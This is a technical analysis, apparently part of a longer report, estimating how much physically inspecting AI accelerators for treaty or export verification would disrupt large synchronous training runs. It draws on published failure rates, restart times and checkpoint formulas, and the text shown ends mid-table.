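# What it costs to remove AI accelerators from a large training run for inspection

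## Why removing one server can stop a whole training run

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Developers train their largest models on thousands of accelerators at once, over weeks or months. Some proposals for verifying compliance with national laws or treaties on AI would have inspectors examine a sample of those accelerators for signs of tampering. The server holding a sampled accelerator would then have to pause or leave the data centre during a run that needs all its servers to work in sync.

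Nobody appears to have published a trial of such an inspection on a large run. But operators have published a good deal about hardware faults, and removing a server for inspection affects a run in much the same way as a server breaking. An estimate of the cost can start from failure data and add assumptions about how long an inspection takes.

### One step of training

Accelerators normally come eight to a server, and a technician removes the whole server from the rack. Training is a long series of steps. In each step, the accelerators process a batch of data, measure the model's error on it, and compute a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error. They then adjust the parameters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which describes work at Meta, reports that a normal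 step takes about 20 seconds. At that rate, a 90-day run would have nearly 390,000 steps.

A large model does not fit in one accelerator's memory, so developers spread it over a group of them. Each group, called a replica, holds one full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026), a paper on locating faulty machines, lists the ways of dividing the work within a replica and what the accelerators must exchange under each. Tensor parallelism cuts individual weight matrices into pieces, and the accelerators must combine their partial results as they go. Pipeline parallelism gives successive blocks of layers to different accelerators, which pass intermediate results forward and gradients back. Context parallelism divides a long input, so the accelerators must share the data that relate one part of the text to another. In models that contain many specialised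 sub-networks, or experts, expert parallelism places the experts on different accelerators and routes each piece of text to the experts it needs.

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 accelerators using several of these methods together. By Wang's figures, each replica had 128 accelerators, divided into 16 pipeline stages, with eight accelerators sharing the matrices of each stage. If those eight are in one server, as they usually are, a replica is a chain of 16 servers that each hold roughly a sixteenth of the layers. Removing one server leaves the other 15 with an incomplete model.

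There were 128 such replicas, and data parallelism ties them together. With N replicas, replica *i* computes a partial gradient *g*ᵢ from its own share of the batch. The replicas then pool their results:

ḡ = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / N, with *n* = N

Every replica applies the same average gradient ḡ, so the copies of the model stay identical. Without exchanging gradients, each replica would become a separate model trained on 1/N of the data. This training is synchronous, meaning that no accelerator can start the next step until all have finished the current one.

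When a server is missing, its replica can no longer produce a gradient. Every other replica then waits, because the average lacks a term. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence, in which losing one node typically interrupts its whole group and losing any group interrupts ordinary data-parallel training. In the smaller of the two cases considered below, one absent server leaves 2,047 healthy ones idle.

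It is mathematically possible to average over N − 1 replicas instead. The difficulty is mostly in the software. Salpekar and colleagues point out that the libraries that carry data between accelerators typically need a full list of members at the start and do not support changing it later. The remaining servers therefore have to shut down their connections and build new ones. Elastic training, in which servers can leave and join while the run continues, needs software written for the purpose.

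### Checkpoints, restarts and spares

An interruption is any event, planned or not, that stops the run. The system periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state, so that a stopped run can resume from there instead of starting over. The Meta system normally writes one to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at 20 seconds a step. A run that has to go back to its last checkpoint loses the work done since then.

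How much the operator has to restart depends on the fault. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training performance, distinguishes three kinds. Some faults require only relaunching the crashed processes, while others require replacing the affected machines. If the cause is unknown, the scheduler reassigns every machine in the job. In each case, the restart time runs from the decision to restart until normal training steps resume. A spare, which is a server kept ready to replace one that fails or leaves, can shorten this time, especially if it is a warm spare, which technicians have already checked and loaded with software.

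Operators summarise all this as effective training time, the share of elapsed time in which the run makes progress that it keeps. This excludes time spent waiting and time spent on steps that are lost when the run returns to an older checkpoint.

In an inspection stop, an interruption to pause or remove servers for inspection, the inspector names the server, so engineers don't have to search for it as they often do after a fault. A fault is hard to trace because all the accelerators hang together, and a healthy one may be the first to report an error. Wang cites production experience in which finding the faulty machine by hand took more than half an hour on average and sometimes days.

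### Why inspectors want to handle the hardware

Checking the chips over a network would be much cheaper than removing them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that accelerators log the training they take part in, using firmware that can prove cryptographically that it is the approved version. But Shavit notes that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine these protections. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) traces the problem to the history of chip security, which has mostly aimed to protect users' secrets, whereas a chip that reports on its user has to resist tampering by that user.

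Physical inspection could catch most such attacks because they damage the chip in ways that Shavit considers nearly impossible to hide from a later examination, particularly if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. Shavit bases this judgement on hardware security generally, not on tests of accelerators, and says only that reliable detection "may be possible". Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that access to data centres can often substitute for technical methods that are not yet fully developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labour-intensive and incapable of continuous monitoring.

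Looking at a server through the rack door is probably not enough to verify it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whose alleged smuggling scheme included setting out dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to probe the equipment and confirm that it works. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors name a random sample of chips by their identifiers, often at short notice and at random times, so the operator would have less freedom to wait for a convenient pause in training.

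### Three kinds of inspection

An inspection's effect on the run depends on what hardware it removes and for how long. A server is out of service from its removal until it is fit to rejoin, which includes any testing after the inspection. The durations below are assumed round numbers, and no source measures them.

In a check in place, the operator pauses the server but leaves it in its rack while inspectors match serial numbers, read the logs and look for damage or broken seals. The assumed duration is 4 hours. Shavit's guess that one inspector could verify at least 1,000 chips a year gives a rough comparison. Assuming 250 eight-hour working days a year, that is two hours a chip, or 16 hours of labour for an eight-chip server. A 4-hour check would therefore need about four inspectors working at the same time. The check would take longer with a smaller team, or if the server failed its tests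 when the power came back. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers protective enclosures around anything from a single chip to a whole rack, and a seal around a rack could require the operator to pause every server inside it.

With removal and return, the server goes to a workbench or laboratory and comes back. Shavit suggests using a neutral site if owners don't want inspectors in their data centres, with sensitive parts such as storage removed first. The assumed time away is 2 days, which is reasonable for a room on the premises but probably too short for anywhere else. Avellar and Grunewald discuss a scheme in which owners would have 24 to 48 hours to ship a requested chip to a nearby embassy or similar office. Shipping the chip there could take the full 2 days, before anyone has examined it, sent it back or tested it again. Customs and a queue at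 the laboratory would add more time.

Permanent removal means the server never rejoins the run. Inspectors might keep it as evidence or destroy it in testing, or the owner might refuse to reconnect hardware that had been in someone else's hands. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an auditing framework whose most demanding level includes destructive tests on samples of hardware, though the framework's designers do not yet think that level is feasible. Unless a spare replaces the removed server, the run is short one server until it ends.

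### Two reference runs

The calculations from here on use two example training runs. The smaller has the size and layout that Wang gives for Llama 3 405B. The larger is based on a test in which Salpekar and colleagues divided about 98,000 accelerators into 12 replicas of 8,192. That test was short, so a full run with this layout is hypothetical. Wang writes that a complete run can occupy a cluster for months. The 90-day length used here is an assumption.

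| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 16,384 | 98,304 |
| Servers | 2,048 | 12,288 |
| Replicas | 128 | 12 |
| Servers in each replica | 16 | 1,024 |
| Planned length (assumed) | 90 days | 90 days |
| One server's share of capacity | 0.05% | 0.008% |
| One replica's share of capacity | 0.8% | 8.3% |

The bottom rows show that a single server makes up a smaller share of the larger run, but its replica makes up a share about ten times greater, because that run has a few very large replicas rather than many small ones.

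### Stopped time and missing capacity

An inspection can cost the run time in two ways. During stopped time the entire run stands still, and an hour lost is an hour lost for every server. Missing capacity is milder: the run continues, only more slowly, because some servers are away. If S is the total stopped time including any work redone, M the time spent below full strength, *f* the share of capacity missing during M, and T the planned length of the run, then

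delay = (S + *f* × M) / T

where T is 2,160 hours for both reference runs. A delay of 1% is a little under 22 hours.

When one server leaves the larger run for 2 days, the delay depends on whether the run can replace it or continue without it. If it can do neither, S is 48 hours and the delay is 2.2%. If the run can drop the affected replica and continue with the other 11, it loses a twelfth of 48 hours, which is 4 hours or about 0.2%, plus short stalls when the replica leaves and rejoins. If a spare takes over, the delay is little more than the time needed to make the swap. The work the missing server would have done in those 2 days equals about 14 seconds of the whole run's output. For the smaller run, the loss is 48 hours if the run has to stop and 22 minutes if it can drop the replica, and the server's own work equals 84 seconds of output.

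Salpekar and colleagues make the same kind of comparison for faults. They estimate that a run on around 100,000 accelerators fails every 18 minutes and that a full restart takes about 10 minutes. That leaves 8 minutes of useful work in every 18, an effective training time of 44%. With their elastic system, the run stops for only 3 of those 10 minutes and uses 11 of its 12 replicas for the other 7, which raises effective training time to 80%. The repair takes just as long in both cases. The 3-minute figure comes from a single full-scale test, so the exact gain is uncertain, but most of it comes from continuing with fewer replicas instead of stopping.

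Stopped time grows with the number of times the run halts, while missing capacity grows with the number of servers removed and how long they are away. If enough spares are ready, a halt to remove fifty servers need not last much longer than a halt to remove one.

In a synchronous run, a single GPU swap can halt thousands of servers, so the burden of inspections depends on how many extra stops they cause and how often the run would have stopped anyway. Avellar and Grunewald think that removing GPUs from active servers on demand is unlikely to burden owners much, since data centres already swap out failed chips and random requests would add only a few more. That seems right about technicians' workload and lost capacity, but it does not settle how much inspections would burden a synchronous run.

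## Measuring how often training runs already stop

Operators publish their interruptions in several forms. Some give a count over a number of days, others an average time between failures or a share of all incidents. Converting each of them to interruptions per 1,000 server-days allows a comparison, where one server-day is one server working in the run for one day. If a run of N servers has *k* interruptions in D days, its rate is

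r = 1,000 × *k* / (N × D)

and a run of N servers with rate r will stop r × N / 1,000 times a day on average. At a rate of 4, one server on its own would stop a run about once in 250 days. With 2,048 such servers, the run stops eight times a day.

The conversion cannot correct for differences in what operators counted. Some included software bugs and planned maintenance, while others included only failures that an automatic check traced to a machine.

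### Meta's record from 2024

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the most detailed account of a single run. It covers 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on "up to" 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or 2,048 servers. The run stopped 466 times, and Meta classed 419 of these interruptions as unexpected and 47 as planned. At full size, the run used 2,048 × 54 = 110,592 server-days, which gives 3.8 unexpected and 0.4 planned interruptions per 1,000 server-days. If the run used fewer GPUs for part of the time, the true rates were higher.

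Counting all 466 interruptions, the run stopped once every 2.8 hours on average. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites that interval as the time between hardware failures, but it also covers planned stops and software bugs. Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which would put hardware failures about 4 hours apart.

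Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions, and faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. Software bugs caused 54, network switches and cables 35, and unplanned maintenance on individual servers 32. Meta's table gives the share from faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The table's counts add up to 419, so the percentage is probably wrong. The error also seems to have carried over into the text, which puts all GPU problems at 58.7% when the counts give 64%.

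Even with a stop every 2.8 hours, effective training time was above 90%. Software handled all but three of the stops without significant help from staff.

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, analysed 11 months of data from two other Meta clusters, which many research teams shared. The larger had about 16,000 A100 GPUs, an older Nvidia model, and the smaller about 8,000. For jobs on more than 128 GPUs, the larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller had 2.34. Kokolis and colleagues counted a job as failed if the scheduler reported a dead server, or if the job crashed within minutes of a serious health-check alarm. They left out planned stops and crashes with no such alarm, so counting as Meta did for Llama 3 would probably have given higher rates.

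The two clusters had the same basic design, but one failed almost three times as often. Technicians also replaced its GPUs about three times as often, so the gap is unlikely to come from how failures were counted alone. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that its workloads may have put more strain on the hardware.

On the larger cluster, the 30-day average varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days. A driver bug was the main cause in late 2023. In spring 2024, engineers added a health check for storage that had failed to mount, and failed mounts became a leading recorded cause. That summer, a handful of servers with bad network links raised the rate again. Part of this variation comes from new checks detecting faults that were probably there before. But a 90-day run could still fall in a period with a high failure rate. At 17.5, a run on 2,048 servers would stop every 40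 minutes on average.

### Newer figures from Meta and ByteDance

Salpekar and colleagues give a lower rate, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, for a job that Meta runs repeatedly on about 32,000 GPUs. That is roughly nine stops a day, and effective training time was 95–97%. Salpekar and colleagues also list the causes of 678 unexpected interruptions. If the rate of 2.3 covers the same events, the list represents about 72 days of training, and its counts can be converted to rates and compared with those for Llama 3.

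| Cause | Llama 3 405B: count | Per 1,000 server-days | 32,000-GPU job: count | Per 1,000 server-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU (computing) | 148 | 1.34 | 50 | 0.17 |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 0.65 | 155 | 0.53 |
| PCIe devices (links inside the server) | not listed | – | 122 | 0.41 |
| Software bugs | 54 | 0.49 | 48 | 0.16 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 0.32 | 36 | 0.12 |
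| Server maintenance | 32 | 0.29 | 42 | 0.14 |
| Communication timeouts | 7 | 0.06 | 61 | 0.21 |
| Silent data corruption and numerical errors | 6 | 0.05 | 37 | 0.13 |
| Solid-state drives | 3 | 0.03 | 30 | 0.10 |
| All causes, including those not shown | 419 | 3.8 | 678 | 2.3 |

Most of the improvement came from interruptions caused by faulty GPU computing, which fell to about an eighth of their earlier rate. Salpekar and colleagues credit this drop to work on specific failure modes and to aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs. High-bandwidth memory is now the top cause of interruptions because GPU computing faults fell much further than memory faults did. The paper describes memory as having risen to the top, and its share of the total did rise, but its rate per server-day fell slightly.

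Other causes became more common. A firmware bug put some drives into a read-only state, and faults in PCIe devices, which Salpekar and colleagues call negligible in the earlier version of the job, ranked second in the new list. Silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error, often took hours or days to investigate manually. An inspected server that came back with such a fault could set the run back far more than one that failed to start.

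The ByteDance data come from two jobs on 9,600 GPUs, or 1,200 servers. One trained a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing each piece of text, for three months. The other trained a mixture-of-experts model for one month. Effective training time reached up to 97%. Wan and colleagues do not state a rate, but they record how their system resolved 175 incidents in the first job and 125 in the second. Assuming 90 and 30 days, those counts give

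175 / (1,200 × 90) × 1,000 = 1.6

125 / (1,200 × 30) × 1,000 = 3.5

Without the restarts that engineers requested, the rates are 1.4 and 2.6. All four figures are probably too low, because the breakdown has no category for failures resolved by retrying, and retries resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 of ByteDance's large jobs. Wan and colleagues attribute the mixture-of-experts job's worse record to its many custom optimisations, which led to more code reversals and manual restarts.

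Two much smaller clusters had failure rates roughly similar to those of clusters many times larger, so a server's own failure rate does not seem to depend much on how many others are in the run. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs, which is 4.9 per 1,000 server-days if each server holds eight GPUs. With so few failures, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 8. *LLM360 K2* (2025), an account of training an open model on 60 servers, reports hardware trouble "almost every week". One incident a week would be 2.4 per 1,000 server-days.

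The age of the hardware can matter much more. *SIGMA* (2025) reports an average of 5.52 disruptions a day during the initial deployment of more than 1,600 accelerators. If each server held eight accelerators, that is up to 28 disruptions per 1,000 server-days, about twelve times the rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job.

| Run or cluster | Accelerators | Interruptions per 1,000 server-days | Events counted |
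|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 3.8 (4.2 with planned stops) | All unexpected interruptions |
| Meta research cluster, larger | about 16,000 | 6.5 | Dead servers and crashes linked to a health-check alarm |
| Meta research cluster, smaller | about 8,000 | 2.3 | The same |
| Meta recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.3 | Training interruptions |
| ByteDance dense model | 9,600 | 1.6, probably too low | Resolved incidents, including manual restarts |
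| ByteDance mixture-of-experts model | 9,600 | 3.5, probably too low | The same |
| 504-GPU cluster | 504 | 4.9 | Failures |
| K2 | 480 | about 2.4 | Hardware problems |
| Newly deployed accelerators in *SIGMA* | over 1,600 | up to 28 | System disruptions |

### How interruptions grow with the size of a run

If servers fail independently and at a steady rate, the average time between interruptions is inversely proportional to the number of servers. Kokolis and colleagues found that this relationship closely matched their records for jobs of 4 to 512 servers on the larger cluster. Extrapolating from it, they project a failure every 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs and every 0.23 hours (about 14 minutes) for one on 131,072.

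Kokolis and colleagues put the average time to failure for 1,024-GPU jobs at 7.9 hours, but this does not match their other figures. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training going through interruptions, repeats the number. At the fitted rate of 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, a 128-server job should run for 29 hours on average before failing. Kokolis and colleagues also give about 10 hours for jobs of around 4,000 GPUs, which should fail sooner than jobs a quarter of the size. The fitted rate is therefore a better guide than the 7.9 hours.

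No operator has published a similar test at 12,288 servers, the size of the larger reference run. Wan and colleagues report that failures usually affect one machine at a time and that simultaneous failures are extremely rare, which supports the assumption of independence. But a very large run depends on more layers of switches and on links between buildings, and a fault in that shared equipment could stop the run even if every server were working.

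### Every 18 minutes or every 51

Salpekar and colleagues measured 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 server-days on 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, a run on 12,288 servers, or about 100,000 GPUs, would be interrupted 28 times a day, or once every 51 minutes. But they give an interval of 18 minutes for a run of that size, which is 80 interruptions a day, or 6.5 per 1,000 server-days, nearly three times the measured rate.

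Salpekar and colleagues do not show how they arrived at 18 minutes. They call it an estimate from their studies in the introduction, attribute it to production data in a later section, and treat it as an assumption in the evaluation. The figure may come from the older research cluster, whose rate of 6.50 interruptions per 1,000 server-days gives one interruption every 18.0 minutes when applied to 12,288 servers. This could be a coincidence, since they don't make the connection. Meta may instead have seen a higher rate per server at the larger scale, because of newer hardware or the network between buildings, and not published the data.

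Other authors also expect frequent stops at this size, but their reasoning relies on a hypothetical link lifetime. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, cites an estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster would have its first failure within half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average. The arithmetic is right, since five years divided by 100,000 links is 26 minutes, but Meta's links interrupted training much less often than once every five years each. Llama 3 had 35 interruptions from switches and cables in 54 days. With one link per GPU, that is one interruption per link about every 69 years, although some links may have failed briefly and recovered without stopping the run.

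The table below applies three rates to the reference runs: 2.3 from Meta's recurring job, 3.8 from Llama 3, and 6.5, which is implied by the 18-minute figure.

| Interruptions per 1,000 server-days | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller run: time between interruptions | 5.1 hours | 3.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Smaller run: interruptions in 90 days | 420 | 700 | 1,200 |
| Larger run: time between interruptions | 51 minutes | 31 minutes | 18 minutes |
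| Larger run: interruptions in 90 days | 2,500 | 4,200 | 7,200 |

Salpekar and colleagues calculate an effective training time of 44% for the 98,304-accelerator run, based on a stop every 18 minutes. With a stop every 51 minutes, the same 10-minute restarts would leave 80%, and their elastic system would reach 93%. An operator at 44% would have little choice but to adopt elastic training, which would also make inspections less disruptive, while an operator at 80% might keep ordinary synchronous training.

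For a mature cluster, 2.3 is the better central estimate because it comes from a described job with a published list of causes, and 6.5 is a reasonable high case. The lower rate makes inspections look worse, because each inspection stop adds proportionally more to the interruptions that would have happened anyway.

### TPUs and rack-scale systems

Nearly all these rates come from Nvidia GPUs in eight-GPU servers. Google has described interruptions in its TPU runs but hasn't published enough to calculate a rate. Its 2023 report on the first Gemini models calls machine failures "commonplace" at such scales and says Google expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. Llama 3's training had a similar rate, with six interruptions from silent data corruption in 54 days, or one every nine days.

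For a later model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports hardware interruptions "multiple times per hour" in a run spread over several pods of 8,960 TPUs, but it does not give the number of pods. If there were two interruptions an hour and eight TPUs count as one server, the run would have needed about 100,000 TPUs, or eleven pods, to match Llama 3's rate of 3.8. With two pods, the rate would have been above 20. The report therefore confirms that an operator can complete a run that is interrupted several times an hour, but it gives little evidence of how reliable each machine was.

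*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) compares the two runs by goodput, a measure close to effective training time. Goodput was 97% for the first Gemini model and 93% for Gemini 2.5, which used a larger system. Elastic training is a large part of why goodput fell only four percentage points in a run with several failures an hour.

Even less public data is available for rack-scale systems such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs so closely that they can work as one unit. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) includes the system's unreliability and the downtime of its backplane, the connecting hardware at the back of the rack, in a cost comparison. When the article appeared in August 2025, nobody had yet done a large-scale training run on the system.

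By 2026 companies were using its successor, the GB300 NVL72, at large scale. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave completed a training benchmark on 8,192 of these GPUs in 2.02 minutes. At Meta's rate of 2.3, a cluster that size would run for 10 hours between interruptions, so a two-minute test provides almost no evidence about reliability. NVIDIA also describes more than 30 stages of factory testing to catch faults early, but gives no failure rate. Neither Google nor NVIDIA appears to have published a failure rate for its newest systems, and the rates above may not hold for them. Removing hardware from a rack-scale system could also disturb more than eight GPUs at a time.

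### Stops that operators choose to make

Failures show how many interruptions a run can survive, but planned stops are a closer comparison for inspections because the operator has decided that the work is worth the lost time. *TrainMover* distinguishes scheduled maintenance, which comes with advance notice, from GPU or CPU failures, which crash the training software immediately.

Llama 3's 47 planned interruptions in 54 days were for automated maintenance, such as firmware upgrades, and for changes that operators made to the configuration or dataset. That is about six a week, or 78 over a 90-day run. Meta also writes that maintenance caused at least one interruption a day, which is slightly more than the planned interruptions alone. The daily figure probably includes the 32 cases of unplanned server maintenance that Meta's table lists as unexpected interruptions, which bring the total to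 79, or about three every two days.

Planned stops don't necessarily become more frequent as a run grows. A change to the dataset halts the whole run once, whether it has 2,000 servers or 12,000. Planned stops made up 10% of Llama 3's interruptions. If the larger reference run had planned stops as often as Llama 3 did, and its other interruptions occurred at the rate of 2.3, planned stops would make up about 3% of its interruptions.

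At ByteDance, engineers' own changes account for a larger share. Wan and colleagues collected 55,365 incidents over three months from 778,135 training jobs of all sizes. Manual restarts to adjust code or data made up 9,582 of them, or 17.3%. Only errors from CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, were more common, at 36.1%. Overloaded processors came third at 11.0%, followed by exhausted processor memory at 10.1% and jobs that hung at 9.9%. These counts can't be converted to a rate without the number of server-days. The categories also describe symptoms, which can mislead about the cause. Among 62 cases of illegal memory access in large jobs, engineers traced 41 to users' code and 21 to the infrastructure.

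In the two 9,600-GPU jobs, each a single long run, engineers deliberately restarted the dense model 20 times in three months, or about once every four and a half days, and the mixture-of-experts model 31 times in one month, or about once a day. Infrastructure faults and manual changes together split a smaller job, on 1,000 GPUs, into 28 runs in 10 days, or about 22 interruptions per 1,000 server-days.

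ByteDance's engineers stop runs to install faster code, change training settings or skip batches of data that disturb the model. They sometimes go back several steps and repeat them to confirm that new code gives the same results. They hold non-urgent updates until the next failure, for up to 24 hours by default, and install them while the run is already down. The number of manual restarts therefore understates how often engineers alter a run.

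All these stops benefit the developer. A faster version of the training code can make up for the time lost in installing it, and ByteDance's improvements made the two jobs 1.25 and 1.58 times as fast. An inspection doesn't speed up the run. Google reports that it kept planned rescheduling to a minimum when it trained the first Gemini model, so operators try to limit even these stops. A developer can also postpone an upgrade that comes at a bad time, but might not be able to postpone a short-notice inspection.

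Meta's "maintenance trains" are the nearest existing practice to a programme of inspections. Meta (2024) describes taking a small group of servers out of production, applying every upgrade that is due, returning them, and moving on to the next group, so that all servers are covered within a guaranteed time. Some of this work takes hours or requires a reboot. The trains stop automatically if spare capacity runs out, and agreements covering large AI jobs let those jobs avoid the interruptions where possible.

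An inspector with a list of servers to check would have to choose how many to take at once, as Meta's engineers do for maintenance. Taking larger groups interrupts training jobs less often but requires more reserve capacity while each group is out of service. Because interruptions are so disruptive to AI training, Meta worked with its AI teams to set the group size, and it reports that this significantly reduced maintenance overhead.

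## Calculating the cost of one stop

When a run stops, it loses the time until normal training resumes, plus any work it has to repeat from the last checkpoint. An inspection stop loses less because the operator knows in advance which server will be removed and when.

### The steps of a restart

After a fault, the operator's software has to notice the problem and find the server responsible. Wan and colleagues report that failures with a clear error message typically take around 60 seconds to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to trace. A hang takes longer, because the job writes nothing to its logs until the communication software times out, which Wan and colleagues say happens after 30 or 60 minutes. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a fast-recovery system from Tsinghua University, gives the default timeout as ten minutes.

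Better monitoring shortens the search for a faulty server. Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool that collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and analyzes it in under 5 seconds. Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 hangs to test the tool, which identified the right server 97.8% of the time, though these jobs used only a few hundred GPUs.

The run then needs a replacement. In the slower of two methods that Salpekar and colleagues timed, the job returns all its GPUs to Meta's internal cloud and requests a full set again, which can take five minutes. Keeping a few GPUs on standby makes this step much shorter.

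A new server also needs its software installed. Zhao and colleagues timed a conventional recovery on 128 GPUs. It took 994 seconds, including 392 to create the software container and 421 to install packages in it. Their own system took 7 seconds for both steps because every host already had a complete copy of the software. This accounts for most of the reduction in total recovery time from 994 seconds to 29. An operator who already keeps servers loaded with the software would gain much less from their system.

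Next, the accelerators have to reconnect. At Meta this took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, so six times as many GPUs took about twelve times as long. These times are for a communication library that Meta had already modified to start faster. With ordinary software, the same step can take 1,000 seconds on 2,048 GPUs, according to a ByteDance result that Zhao and colleagues cite.

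The servers also start the training program, run health checks and load the checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues found that these tasks did not take much longer on larger runs. Loading can still be slow if every replica reads from the same storage. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives a rough estimate for Llama 3 405B in *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*. If each of 128 replicas reads a 4,860-gigabyte checkpoint from shared storage that delivers 2 terabytes a second, loading takes about 5 minutes.

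The first training step is also slow. At Meta it can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step, because the software has to compile code and fetch the next batches of data. The run then repeats the work it had done since the last checkpoint.

| Step | After a fault | In an inspection stop |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | About 1 minute with a clear error; 10 to 60 minutes if a hang lasts until the timeout | None |
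| Finding the server | 2 to 15 minutes with a clear error; sometimes hours without one | None |
| Getting a replacement | Up to 5 minutes; much less with a standby | The operator can prepare it beforehand |
| Starting the software | Seconds to about 14 minutes | The operator can prepare it beforehand |
| Reconnecting | 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs; about 200 seconds at 98,000 | The same |
| Loading the checkpoint | Up to about 5 minutes | The same |
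| First training step | Up to several minutes | The same |
| Repeating lost work | Half the checkpoint interval on average | None if the operator saves first |

Physically removing a server doesn't have to lengthen the stop. Once the software has dropped the server from the job, technicians can take it out of the rack while the run continues on a replacement, as long as they don't disturb the equipment around it.

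### How long the whole restart takes

Salpekar and colleagues report that the whole recovery takes up to 10 minutes with about 98,000 GPUs. They warn that some steps vary a lot between attempts and that tests of this size were too expensive to repeat, so 10 minutes is a rough figure.

*MoFa* reports average recovery times from a cluster of thousands of GPUs. Recovery took 141 seconds when the software only had to relaunch crashed processes, 262 seconds when it replaced the affected machines, and 307 seconds when it reassigned every machine in the job. These cases occurred in a ratio of about 3:6:1, which gives an overall average of 230 seconds. An inspection stop most resembles the 262-second case, because one machine leaves and the rest stay.

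Operators' published totals can be used to check these times. Training of Llama 3 405B stopped 466 times in 54 days, and its effective training time was still above 90%. The average stop therefore lost less than 17 minutes, including repeated work and pauses to save checkpoints. Meta's 32,000-GPU job lost 3–5% of its time to recovery with about nine stops a day, which is 5 to 8 minutes per stop. ByteDance's dense model lost about 3% of three months over 175 recorded incidents, or 22 minutes each, which is probably too high because the incident count is incomplete.

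*MoFa*'s projections include a recovery time that grows linearly with the number of GPUs, from 134 seconds at 128 GPUs to 228 seconds at 1,024. Extending that trend to 16,384 GPUs would give half an hour, which is too long to be consistent with the Llama 3 record. Recovery takes longer on bigger runs, but not in proportion to their size.

The calculations below assume a restart time of 5 minutes for the smaller reference run and 10 minutes for the larger. Five minutes is slightly longer than *MoFa*'s time for replacing a machine and is consistent with the results from Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Ten minutes is Meta's upper figure for a run almost exactly the size of the larger one.

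### A formula for effective training time

Kokolis and colleagues derive an approximation for effective training time, and *MoFa* uses the same one. It needs five quantities:

- N, the number of servers
- r, the number of failures per server-day, so that a rate of 3.8 per 1,000 server-days is 0.0038
- u, the restart time
- Δt, the training time between checkpoints
- w, the time for which training pauses to save each checkpoint

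The last three are in days, to match r. The run fails N·r times a day. Each failure takes up the restart time u, plus the time needed to repeat the work done since the last checkpoint. A failure is equally likely at any moment between two checkpoints, so the repeated work averages Δt/2. Failures therefore take up a share N·r·(u + Δt/2) of the elapsed time.

In the time that is left, the run pauses for w after every Δt of training. Only Δt/(Δt + w) of that time is training, which is the same as 1/(1 + w/Δt). Multiplying the two shares gives

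effective training time = (1 − N·r·(u + Δt/2)) / (1 + w/Δt)

The operator can choose Δt. Saving more often means less repeated work but more pauses. The loss from repeated work is N·r·Δt/2 and the loss from pauses is about w/Δt. Their sum is smallest where its derivative is zero:

−w/Δt² + N·r/2 = 0, so Δt = √(2w/(N·r))

Engineers call this the Young–Daly interval, after papers by Young in 1974 and Daly in 2006. At this interval, the run loses as much time to repeated work as to pauses.

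Suppose the smaller reference run fails every 186 minutes, as Llama 3 did, so that 1/(N·r) is 186 minutes. The restart time u is 5 minutes. The pause w is an assumed 0.1 minute, or 6 seconds. For comparison, Epoch AI calculates that Llama 3's storage could take in a whole checkpoint in 2.4 seconds. Then

Δt = √(2 × 0.1 × 186) = 6.1 minutes

effective training time = (1 − (5 + 3.05)/186) / (1 + 0.1/6.1) = 94%

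The next table repeats the calculation for the lower failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 2.3 per 1,000 server-days, and for the larger run.

| | Smaller run, rate 2.3 | Smaller run, Llama 3's rate | Larger run, rate 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 306 minutes | 186 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Restart time (assumed) | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
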